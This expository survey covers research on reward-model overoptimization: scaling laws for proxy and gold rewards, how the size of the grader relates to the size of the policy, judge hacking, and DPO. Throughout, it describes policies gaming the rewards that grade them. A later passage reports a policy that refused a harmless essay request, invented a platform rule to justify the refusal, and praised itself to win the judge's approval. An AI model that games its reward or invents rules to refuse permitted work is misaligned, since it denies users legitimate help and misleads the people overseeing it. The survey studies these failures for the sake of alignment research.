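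One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter proxy choosing among the 1.2-billion-parameter policy's answers. With 10 samples, the proxy chose "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 and 1,000 samples, it chose an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it chose an answer about a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the paper's curves are smooth only after averaging over many prompts. The gold model scored the pothole answer above "A sponge", so a high gold reward does not guarantee a correct answer.

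### The two curves and their peaks

On average, gold reward rose at first and then fell, under both methods. Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula described the gold reward R at distance d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n it is

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

Each method has its own α and β, which come from fitting the curve to the data. (This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty.) Roughly, α determines how fast gold reward rises at the start, and β determines how quickly the gains shrink.

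To find the peak, set the slope of the curve to zero. The best-of-n formula expands to αd − βd², with slope α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α / (2β)

and its height is α²/(4β). A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples. If β falls to 0.15, the peak moves to 11.1 nats, which would take about 180,000 samples. Best-of-n becomes impractical for finding the peak of a good reward model.

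The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β − β log d. This is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

and its height is β times that distance. Take α = 1 and β = 0.5, again invented values. Then α/β − 1 is 1, so d is 2.72 and the KL divergence at the peak is 7.4 nats. If β is 0.4 instead, the exponent is 1.5, so d is 4.48 and the KL divergence is 20 nats. A 20% reduction in β has moved the peak 2.7 times further out in KL divergence, while the peak's height has gone up by about a third, from 1.36 to 1.79. Because β sits inside an exponential, a small error in estimating it also causes a large error in the predicted peak.

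Overshooting the peak loses less of the gain under the second formula. At twice the peak distance, best-of-n has lost its entire gain, while reinforcement learning still has 61% of its peak gain.

The evidence for the best-of-n formula is better than the evidence for the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested it in a new experiment with n up to 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing all the data, and could only check that constants fitted to the early part of a run predicted the later part. That formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it must be wrong for very small amounts of training. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) would fix the slope, but the new curve extrapolated substantially worse. A power law needed a third constant, and its best fits were close to the logarithm.

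Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tried the second formula on methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. They used summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4's judgements in place of gold reward. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula, did about as well. The rise and fall seems robust, but the exact form of the decline is much less certain.

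Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the original pattern with open models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion, and their gold model had 7 billion. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Because best-of-n needs so many samples, they stopped at 12,500 per prompt, or 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many answers for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

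In training runs with human labels, developers see the proxy reward but have no gold curve, and the proxy reward does not show where gold reward starts to fall. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward kept rising, roughly in proportion to d at high KL divergence, and that neither formula predicted it satisfactorily. In a test where the policy and the reward model both had 1.2 billion parameters, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but left the gold reward unchanged, so its effect resembled stopping the run early. The researchers warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings.

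### Enlarging the reward model

The central experiment held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 pairs, and varied only the proxy's size. With larger proxies, the gold reward peaked at a higher value and at a higher KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every reward model, so only β varied with size. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with size.

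In both cases β fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so multiplying the reward model's size by a given factor reduces β by about the same amount each time. In the invented example below, α is always 1 and β falls by 0.05 with each tenfold increase in size.

| Reward model parameters | β | KL divergence at the gold peak | Height of the gold peak |
|---|---|---|---|
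| 3 million | 0.55 | 5.1 nats | 1.25 |
| 30 million | 0.50 | 7.4 nats | 1.36 |
| 300 million | 0.45 | 11.5 nats | 1.53 |
| 3 billion | 0.40 | 20.1 nats | 1.79 |

In this example, making the reward model a thousand times larger raises the peak by less than half. Doubling the KL divergence at the peak, from 7.4 to 14.8 nats, would require a reward model about 30 times larger. Equal reductions in β have a growing effect on the peak, however, so the returns do not shrink with each step. The logarithmic trend cannot continue forever, because β would eventually reach zero, where the formula predicts no peak.

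These results clearly show that a larger grader helps a given policy. They also bear indirectly on the exponent g, which describes how fast the grader must grow with the policy. If developers train larger policies to a higher KL divergence, they need a larger grader for that reason alone, and because of the logarithm, the extra distance requires a much larger one.

Coste and colleagues also note that a larger reward model can require pretraining a larger language model first, because reward models start as pretrained language models. Developers who already have language models in several sizes avoid most of that expense.

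### Changing the amount of data

The researchers also varied the number of comparisons, mainly with a 12-million-parameter proxy. More comparisons produced higher gold reward and less overoptimization. The two constants changed less regularly with data than with parameters, and Gao and colleagues did not offer a formula. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in 2026, the √log M law.

Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. After 2,000 comparisons the average loss was 0.686, compared with 0.693 (log 2) for guessing. To check whether the smaller runs had too few training steps, the researchers made four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons. The loss fell only to 0.684, and the gold reward after optimization did not improve. Training on 8,000 distinct comparisons did substantially better, with an average loss of 0.655.

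Past the threshold, larger reward models generally improved faster with more data. However, they did not need much less data to reach the threshold. This contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, and the researchers thought it might be an artefact of their set-up.

Gao and colleagues also hypothesized that two reward models with the same validation loss (the loss on the 10,000 held-out pairs) would be equally robust to optimization, however they had reached it. To test this, they compared the validation loss of reward models of many sizes, trained on different amounts of data, with their scores under best-of-1,000. They called the evidence for the hypothesis weak. If it were true, developers could measure a reward model's robustness without running reinforcement learning, and could make up for a smaller reward model by collecting more labels. A larger policy might then need a better reward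 model, but not a larger one.

Later results count against a strong version of the hypothesis. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter generative reward model and saved copies of it during training. One copy agreed with the gold labels on 79.2% of a fixed set of story pairs and a later copy agreed on 82.3%, yet the earlier copy produced better policies when used for training. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, each trained policy also implies a reward for every answer. Among policies of the same size, the accuracy of that implied reward in picking the preferred answer had no discernible relation to the quality of the policy's own answers. Both studies used accuracy, which is a coarser measure than loss, and neither used PPO. Still, performance on a fixed set of answers is weak evidence of how a reward model will score the answers that a policy reaches later in training,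 where extremal failures occur.

### A larger policy against the same reward model

The part of the paper most relevant to whether reward models must grow with their policies is a brief comparison of two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues tested each policy with both a 12-million-parameter reward model and a 3-billion-parameter one.

| Policy parameters | Reward model parameters | Size ratio |
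|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 12 million | 1 to 100 |
| 6 billion | 12 million | 1 to 500 |
| 1.2 billion | 3 billion | 2.5 to 1 |
| 6 billion | 3 billion | 1 to 2 |

The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and improved less before its peak, most visibly under best-of-n. The gold reward of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the researchers had thought the larger policy might overoptimize much sooner, as a policy does when its reward model is smaller. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which measures how far the policy has exploited the proxy, was also almost the same. The results with the 3-billion-parameter reward model were similar. After the same number of training steps, the larger policy's KL divergence was lower than the smaller policy's.

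The result implies an exponent g close to zero, whether developers require an equal KL divergence at the gold peak or an equal gap between proxy and gold reward. The result held even when the policy was 500 times the size of the reward model.

A fivefold difference in policy size is a weak test, though. If g were 1, only the size ratio would matter, and enlarging the policy fivefold would have the same effect on the peak as shrinking the reward model fivefold. In the invented example above, shrinking a 30-million-parameter reward model that much raises β from 0.50 to about 0.535 and moves the gold peak from 7.4 nats to 5.7. Gold reward is nearly flat around its maximum, and the original curve is within 1% of its peak at 5.7 nats, so ordinary noise between training runs could hide a shift of that size. The real dependence on reward model size may be steeper than in the example, which would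 make a shift easier to see. Even so, the comparison is better at ruling out a large effect than a modest one, and policies differing in size by a factor of 100 would have been a much stronger test.

The result also looks different when judged by the share of the proxy gain that is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both policies end with a gap of 0.5 between proxy and gold reward, and that both scores started at zero. If the smaller policy gained 1.0 in gold reward, its proxy gain was 1.5, of which 67% was real. If the larger policy gained only 0.6, its proxy gain was 1.1, of which 55% was real. Exploitation therefore made up more of the larger policy's proxy gain, and developers who cared about that share would want a somewhat better grader for it.

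Gao and colleagues offered one possible explanation for the matching peaks, drawn from *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022). That paper showed that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same structure as Bayesian inference, which updates prior probabilities on evidence. The starting policy is the prior, and the reward is the evidence. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(reward / penalty weight) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. With a penalty weight of 0.5, if one answer scores 1 point more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of 7.4. Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in their main experiments, but they argued that the account carries over because the penalty acted like early stopping when they tested it.

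On this view, the policy matters only through its prior. Both starting policies had learned to imitate the same human-written answers, though the larger one did so more accurately. If that leaves them about equally likely to give a particular kind of overrated answer, the same grader should fail for both at about the same KL divergence, for the reason given earlier.

The explanation would fit the data, but the researchers offered it only as an untested hypothesis. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that their theory did not yet explain why reward rises roughly in a straight line with d. If the hypothesis is right, it applies only to policies that differ mainly in how well they imitate people, not to a larger policy that has also learned to exploit the grader. Later studies have tried more policy sizes, with less uniform results.

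### Limits of the synthetic method

Gao and colleagues stressed that they had tried only two policy sizes and could have missed a trend. They also worked mainly in one environment, InstructGPT's, although they saw results that looked similar with WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web. Other PPO settings might have given different trends.

The gold model creates more serious problems. It was a GPT-3 model like the proxies and the policies, and related models may share blind spots. When the gold model and a proxy both overrate an answer, that answer counts as a success. In the version of the paper published in 2023, Gao and colleagues added that the method can give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the size of the gold model. The largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model. A proxy of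 the same size, with enough labels, might learn to copy the gold model almost perfectly, mistakes included, and then the gold curve would hardly bend. Human preferences would be harder to copy. Some of the apparent benefit of larger reward models could therefore come from their growing resemblance to the gold model, and β might fall more slowly with size when people supply the labels.

The policy comparison has a related weakness, because the larger policy had as many parameters as the gold model. Whether reward models must grow with policies depends on what happens when a policy becomes capable enough to exploit flaws in the models that score it. In these experiments, exploiting a flaw shared by the proxy and the gold model would not have counted as exploitation.

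Gao and colleagues also cautioned that their scaling laws might no longer hold once models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs were too weak to do. This change might happen suddenly at some level of capability, in which case the smooth trends below that level would not predict it.

Finally, the experiments treat the labels as the truth. Human annotators sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they wanted. The paper cites a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as though it were grasping a ball. Gao and colleagues considered this gap between labels and intent the main limitation of their work, since their set-up could not capture it. A larger reward model would not close the gap, because if annotators consistently reward the appearance of a grasp, the larger model will learn to reward that appearance more accurately.

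## Experiments that vary both grader and policy size

The 2022 experiments found almost no effect of policy size, but they compared only two policies, one five times larger than the other. In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues covered a wider range on a creative writing task, with policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and graders of 0.6 to 14 billion.

### Short stories and a learned gold judge

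The graders were generative reward models, called judges, which read two stories written for the same prompt and pick the better one. The policies and judges all came from Qwen3, a family of open language models. To make the gold judge, the researchers trained the 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, counting the story with more votes as the better one. On 1,000 other pairs, the gold judge agreed with the votes 79% of the time. The researchers then trained the smaller judges on about 22,000 more pairs labelled by the gold judge.

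The researchers trained two kinds of judge at each of five sizes. Answer-only judges output only a verdict and were trained to imitate the gold labels. Reasoning judges write out their thinking first and were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict.

The policies learned by online direct preference optimization (DPO). At each step the policy writes two stories per prompt, and the judge compares them twice, once in each order, to cancel out any bias toward the story shown first. The algorithm drops ties and updates the policy to make the preferred story more likely relative to the other. A run lasted about 460 steps. Every ten steps the policy wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts, and the researchers calculated Elo ratings from the gold judge's comparisons. Elo is the Bradley–Terry formula on another scale, where a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance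 of winning a comparison and a lead of 400 means 91%.

The study tested only the eight pairings of sizes in which the policy or the judge had 4 billion parameters. It ran each pairing once with an answer-only judge and once with a reasoning judge.

### Gains from judges larger than the policy

Raychev and colleagues summarized each run by the average gold Elo of its five best snapshots. These are the results for the four pairings with the highest ratings:

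| Policy parameters | Judge parameters | Size ratio | Elo, answer-only judge | Elo, reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 1 | 1467 | about 1326 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 2 | 1513 | 1488 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 3.5 | 1630 | 1437 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 0.5 | 1645 | 1402 |

With a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing the 4-billion answer-only judge with the 14-billion one added 163 points, which means the gold judge would prefer the resulting stories to those from the smaller judge about 72% of the time. Enlarging a judge beyond the size of its policy can therefore still help. Reasoning judges also improved with size, but less steadily, with the 8-billion one doing slightly better than the 14-billion one.

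These ratings mostly show how far a policy improves in a fixed number of steps. The answer-only runs in the table reached their highest rating between steps 420 and 460, close to the end, so they may have ended before overoptimization set in. In a sweep over the KL penalty, weakening it fifty-fold raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1122, which would be surprising if the policies were already overoptimized.

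Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment that did reach the decline, reported in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps against answer-only judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and used a 120-billion-parameter model for the gold scores. Larger judges generally delayed the fall in gold score and raised its peak, but by the end every policy was severely exploiting its judge. The two studies used different training algorithms, so their step counts are not directly comparable.

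### Larger policies against the same judge

Among policies trained against the 4-billion answer-only judge, gold ratings rose with each increase in policy size, and the 8-billion policy finished 178 points above the 4-billion one. This is weak evidence about whether the judge was good enough for the larger policies, since a larger policy would probably write better stories under any competent judge.

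The timing of the peaks is more informative. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best at the end of the run, while the 4-billion policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion policy around step 130. In a separate set of ratings for the 4-billion policy, the rating from its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

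If larger policies needed larger graders, we would expect them to peak earlier. However, Gao and colleagues compared their policies by KL divergence, and a policy that peaks in fewer steps may just have moved away from its starting point faster. Raychev and colleagues had KL figures, but some had been smoothed before they were saved. The researchers could not fully reconstruct how, so they drew no quantitative conclusions from the figures. They suggested that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but did not claim to have shown it. The 8-billion-parameter policy also had the highest peak of the four, so a developer who stops at the peak would not need a larger judge to benefit from the larger policy. A developer who cannot see the gold score might want a judge that stays reliable for longer.

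The gap between the two kinds of judge also widened as the policy grew. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the answer-only judge's lead over the reasoning judge in gold Elo was −19 for the 0.6-billion policy, 94 for the 1.7-billion, 141 for the 4-billion and 243 for the 8-billion. The same reasoning judge was roughly as good a trainer as the answer-only judge only for the smallest policy. This is some of the best evidence in the study that whether a grader is adequate depends on the policy it trains, although it comes from a single run per pairing and concerns the kind of judge, not its size.

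### The fitted trend and the missing pairings

Raychev and colleagues summarized all 16 runs with a formula in which Elo rises in a straight line with the logarithm of each model's size. For one kind of judge it has the form

gold Elo = constant + a × log₂(policy size) + b × log₂(judge size)

For answer-only judges, doubling the policy size adds 176 points (a) and doubling the judge size adds 136 (b). For reasoning judges, the gains are 119 and 116. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the ratings, but it has six constants fitted to 16 runs, and its typical error is about 51 points.

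The slopes can also be far off for a particular step. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, doubling the answer-only judge from 4 to 8 billion parameters added 46 points, while doubling the policy and keeping the judge at 4 billion added 178. With reasoning judges, the larger judge added more, about 162 points compared with 76 for the larger policy. The researchers warn against using the slopes as predictions or as a rule for dividing compute between the two models.

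More importantly for the exponent g, the formula adds the two effects separately. Doubling the judge is worth 136 points whether the policy has 0.6 billion parameters or 8 billion. If larger policies needed larger judges, doubling the judge should be worth more for a large policy than for a small one. To represent that, the formula would need an extra term, such as

c × p × j

where p is the number of doublings that separate the policy from 4 billion parameters, and j is the same for the judge. A positive c would mean that larger policies gain more from larger judges.

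No analysis of these 16 runs could estimate c. One of the two models always had 4 billion parameters, so either p or j was zero in every run. The extra term was therefore always zero, and any value of c fits the data equally well. The value of c changes the formula's predictions only for pairings that nobody ran. For an 8-billion policy with an 8-billion answer-only judge, the formula predicts 312 points more than for the 4-billion pair if c is 0, and 362 more if c is 50. Measuring c would require runs where both models differ from 4 billion, such as an 8-billion policy with a 14-billion judge and a 1.7-billion policy with a 0.6-billion judge.

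### Doubts about the gold judge

Answer-only judges trained the better policy in seven of the eight pairings, and their average advantage across all eight was 107 points. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, though, when tested on the fixed set of human-written stories. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the result doesn't show that reasoning itself does harm. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning judges trained only by reinforcement learning, as Raychev's were, led to the same exploitation as answer-only ones. Judges that had first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning produced policies with high and rising gold scores.

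But those policies had also learned to fool the gold judge. When asked for a 350-word essay on personal habits, one policy refused, invented a platform policy that forbade the request, and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge scored such answers highly, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against them.

Nothing so blatant turned up in the stories, but there were signs that gold Elo did not capture everything. In the pairing of two 4-billion-parameter models, 94% of the stories from the answer-only run's best snapshot began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also had a different model, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, compare stories from the answer-only and reasoning runs. It chose the answer-only story in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%), which the researchers called inconclusive.

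That check compared kinds of judge, so the evidence for gains from larger judges still depends on the one gold judge. The gold judge was itself an answer-only Qwen3 model, and all the smaller judges were trained on its labels. As in the 2022 experiments, a larger judge may look better partly because it copies the gold judge's mistakes. The researchers also suspect, but have not tested, that fine-tuned judges fall back on their original models' preferences on unfamiliar stories. If so, the gold judge and the answer-only judges could agree because they share a starting point. The reported uncertainty covers only the stored comparisons, not the variation between training runs.

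### Judge quality against the size ratio

Experiments on maths problems don't need a gold judge, because a program can check the final answer. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems, using judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The judges were ordinary chat models that Wang did not train further. Each judge was given a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and the reward was its confidence that the solution was right.

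Wang fixed each judge's cut-off at the start so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions, then tracked how many wrong ones it accepted during training. The "fooled" score below is 0% if the judge accepts no more wrong solutions than it did at the start, and 100% if it accepts them all. Accuracy is the chance that, before training, the judge scored a random correct solution higher than a random wrong one.

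| Judge | Fooled, 0.5-billion policy | Fooled, 1.5-billion policy | Accuracy, 0.5-billion policy | Accuracy, 1.5-billion policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 97.5% | 96.5% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 81.6% | 65.4% | 84.4% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 37.4% | 41.4% | 88.5% | 87.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 83.4% | 80.2% | 76.2% | 69.7% |

Tripling the policy's size changed the fooled score much less than enlarging the judge did, and not in a consistent direction. Wang had also chosen pairings in advance to test whether the size ratio determined the outcome. The 3-billion judge reached a fooled score of 50% after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7-billion judge, even though the 3-billion judge was 6.3 times the size of its policy and the 7-billion judge only 4.9 times the size of its larger one. A second comparison, between ratios of 3.1 and 2.0,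 came out the same way. Over this narrow range, then, the judge did not need to grow in proportion to the policy, so g was below 1.

The table contains a hint that policy size matters. Before training began, all four judges were less accurate on the larger policy's solutions, by 1 to 7 percentage points. This fits the earlier argument about noise, that a grader has more trouble separating answers that are closer in quality, although the larger policy's mistakes might instead be harder to detect.

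The experiment is weaker than the pairings suggest. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many of the problems as the policy did, so Wang could not test a policy that was clearly more capable than its judge. Across all 12 combinations, Wang could not formally separate the effects of the judge's accuracy from those of the skill gap between judge and policy. The judge's family also mattered a great deal. Among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the fooled score against the smaller policy was 37% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo, another open family. No judge reliably improved the policy's accuracy on new problems, so there was no rise and fall in quality to show where overoptimization began. With the same training recipe, using correct answers as the reward did improve the larger policy, by about 5 percentage points.

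Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did use a judge weaker than the policy and found that weakening it further sped up exploitation, but they again varied only the judge. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) tested several reward models with several starting policies of up to 3 billion parameters, and reports that the best reward model differed from one policy to another. Part of the reason is that a policy learns little from a reward model that gives nearly the same score to all of the policy's answers, and how much the scores vary depends on which answers the policy writes. Matching a grader to a policy may therefore involve more than choosing the grader's size.

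### Policies that act as their own grader

DPO can also run on a fixed set of labelled pairs, with no judge at all. In that form the policy itself serves as the reward model. Recall that the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / β). Turning this around gives the reward that a policy implies for an answer:

implied reward = β × log(policy's probability / starting policy's probability)

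plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt, and so cancels when two answers are compared. DPO adjusts the policy until these implied rewards match the annotators' choices under the Bradley–Terry formula. For a lead of 1 point, an answer's relative probability has to rise 7.4-fold at β = 0.5, as in the earlier example, but about 22,000-fold at β = 0.1, so a small β leads to a large KL divergence.

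*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows formally, by the same algebra, that every DPO policy is the best possible policy for its own implied reward. The grader and the policy are the same network, so their size ratio is always 1.

Overoptimization still occurred when Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of β for each. As KL divergence increased, GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to the dataset's more often at first, then less often. Many of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse.

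The smallest model fared worst. At the same values of β, it reached a much higher KL divergence than the others, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization, and showed little or none with IPO, one of the three methods. This agrees with Lambert, who lists larger policies among the ways to gain reward with less KL divergence.

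If graders had to grow exactly as fast as policies to prevent overoptimization, models that are their own graders should overoptimize equally at every size. The larger ones overoptimized less, which again suggests an exponent below 1. The inference is loose, though, because the policy and the implied grader can't be enlarged separately, so the improvement may come from either or both.

Rafailov and colleagues also found that a summary's length predicted its implied reward much better for the 1-billion model than for the two larger ones. They suggested that a model with limited capacity falls back on simple features such as length. In another experiment they corrected for length during training, but the 2.8-billion model still overoptimized, so length was not the only cause.

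Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, later found the same pattern in models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, with sensitivity to length falling as the underlying model became more capable. They traced this sensitivity to DPO's objective, which responds most strongly to changes in low probabilities. A long answer's probability is very low because it is the product of many word-by-word probabilities, so training pushes hardest towards long preferred answers. Reducing the weight of the extra length made answers 10% to 40% shorter and improved the benchmark results.

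The labels also leave much of a policy's behaviour undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, all equally likely at the start, and two annotators disagree about which of the first two is better. DPO's loss depends only on the policy's relative probabilities for those two. A policy that gives them 50% each fits the labels perfectly, but so does one that gives them 0.5% each and puts the remaining 99% on the third answer, which nobody has rated. In a small simulation with a single labelled preference, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO and two related methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data. With a separate reward model, developers can score such answers when the policy writes them and collect new labels, whereas offline DPO trains only on the answers already in the dataset.

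*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes a version of DPO that reweights the fixed training pairs to better reflect what the current policy would write. On a summarization task with weak KL penalties, this version kept the KL divergence much lower than ordinary DPO did and showed no overoptimization.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found that the reward implied by DPO fitted its training data about as well as a separate reward model, but predicted preferences less well on new data, especially data unlike the training set. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports the same tendency and looks for the cause in how the two kinds of model compute a reward. A DPO policy is therefore probably a weaker grader than a separate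 reward model with the same number of parameters, so its size ratio of 1 overstates its grading ability.

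## Training runs on human preference data

In the experiments described so far, another model or a program decided which answers were better. Researchers who fit reward models to human choices have no gold score to track, so they check the trained policies afterwards with new human comparisons or public benchmarks.

### Reward models and policies of equal size

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic trained an early assistant. Crowdworkers talked with a language model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful of two replies. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers fitted reward models to these choices at seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and trained policies at the same sizes.

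On the helpfulness data, a simple formula approximated how often a reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choice:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(G / 10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(M / 80,000)

where G is the reward model's number of parameters and M is the number of comparisons. By this formula, doubling the comparisons helps about as much as making the reward model 4.4 times larger. Human comparisons of summaries did not follow such a simple trend. Behaviour there changed sharply between reward models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion. Bai and colleagues wondered whether this was because a 6-billion-parameter model had written the summaries. If so, a grader might need to be about as large as the model whose work it judges, but one dataset is thin support for that.

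The researchers also tested how well reward models stay accurate when a policy is optimized against them. Asking crowdworkers to compare snapshots throughout training was slow and expensive, so the researchers split their comparisons in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one model and scored it with the other, held-out model. If the policy exploits quirks that the first model learned from its half of the data, the held-out score should lag behind the first model's score.

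The researchers ran this test twice, once training all seven policies against a 52-billion-parameter reward model and once training each policy against a reward model of its own size. Held-out reward models of all seven sizes then scored every policy. The training and held-out scores agreed at first, but later the held-out score was lower. In one run they agreed for about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were more robust, and small policies trained against reward models of their own size eventually received low scores from the 52-billion-parameter held-out model.

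The size ratio in these matched pairs is always 1, as it is for DPO policies. The small pairs again did worse than the large ones, which suggests an exponent below 1. However, 52-billion-parameter models wrote almost all the replies in the comparison data, so a small policy's replies were unlike most of those used to train the reward models. Small policies were also less stable, and the researchers cut some runs short. Either problem could make the small pairs do worse, whatever the value of g.

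Like the 2022 gold model, the held-out reward model may make the same mistakes as the one used in training, so Bai and colleagues did not consider the experiments conclusive. Replies in these runs were at most 32 tokens (roughly 25 words), so the policies could do little to exploit a preference for length.

For much of training, reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. Bai and colleagues explained this by supposing that training changes the policy by a small amount ε. The starting policy was not optimized for this reward, so the reward should change in proportion to ε. KL divergence is zero when ε is zero and can never be negative, so for small changes it grows as ε². The gain in reward should therefore be proportional to the square root of the KL divergence.

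Policies of different sizes trained against the same reward model had roughly parallel reward lines, which means developers might be able to predict a large policy's reward from its starting score and the slope of a smaller policy's line. Gao and colleagues later found that their larger policy gained less gold reward before its peak, so the lines may not be parallel in general.

Crowdworkers also compared snapshots of the assistants from different points in training. The assistants' ratings improved over training, but by much less than the reward model had predicted. Part of the gap arose because the reward model had scored single replies to prepared conversations, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models. The reward model's predictions were closer to the human ratings when it scored the crowdworkers' own conversations.

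One failure had little to do with the reward model's size. Early in the project, many policies answered any remotely sensitive question by urging the user to seek therapy or professional help. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too far for harmlessness. The crowdworkers had always picked the more harmful reply, so the data showed what to avoid but not how to respond thoughtfully to a harmful request, and a larger reward model would have learned from the same incomplete data.

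### Reward models up to ten times the policy's size

*Nemotron-Cascade* includes a more recent comparison, in which Nvidia researchers trained reward models of four sizes on the same 82,000 pairs of answers. People annotated about 46,000 of the pairs. To make the rest, the researchers had a strong model answer a slightly off-topic version of a prompt, then paired its answer with a better one from a weaker model. All four reward models started from Qwen2.5 open language models and had scalar heads.

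The researchers first tested the reward models on RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Each score is the percentage of pairs in which the model picked the better answer.

| Reward model parameters | Size relative to the 7-billion policy | RewardBench, overall | RewardBench, hard chat questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1 | 91.98 | 85.09 |
| 14 billion | 2 | 93.22 | 87.72 |
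| 32 billion | 4.6 | 93.56 | 89.04 |
| 72 billion | 10 | 95.15 | 89.69 |

A tenfold increase in size cut the error rate from about 8% to 5%. The starting model also mattered. A 14-billion-parameter reward model built on the newer Qwen3 family scored 91.72, slightly below the 7-billion-parameter one in the table. A 72-billion-parameter model from *WorldPM* (2025), already trained on 15 million preference pairs, scored 94.08, also below the ordinary 72-billion-parameter model.

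The researchers then used each of the four reward models to train the same policy, a 7-billion-parameter model that already specialized in maths and code. They tested the trained policies on ArenaHard, where a language model compares a policy's answers to difficult user requests with a reference model's answers. Such judges tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers, so ArenaHard also has a "style control" version that corrects for this.

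The 72-billion-parameter reward model produced the best policy under style control. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter model lost much of its score when the researchers turned style control on, which is unsurprising because it tended to write longer answers. Smaller reward models seem to have learned more about the style of a good answer than about its content.

The larger reward model also helped outside chat. The policy's accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, was about 3% higher with the 72-billion-parameter reward model than with the 7-billion one, although the researchers had removed maths prompts from this stage of training. Scores on coding benchmarks differed by less than 1%. In earlier experiments, leaving maths prompts in had lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by about 2%, so the choice of prompts mattered almost as much as a tenfold change in reward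 model size.

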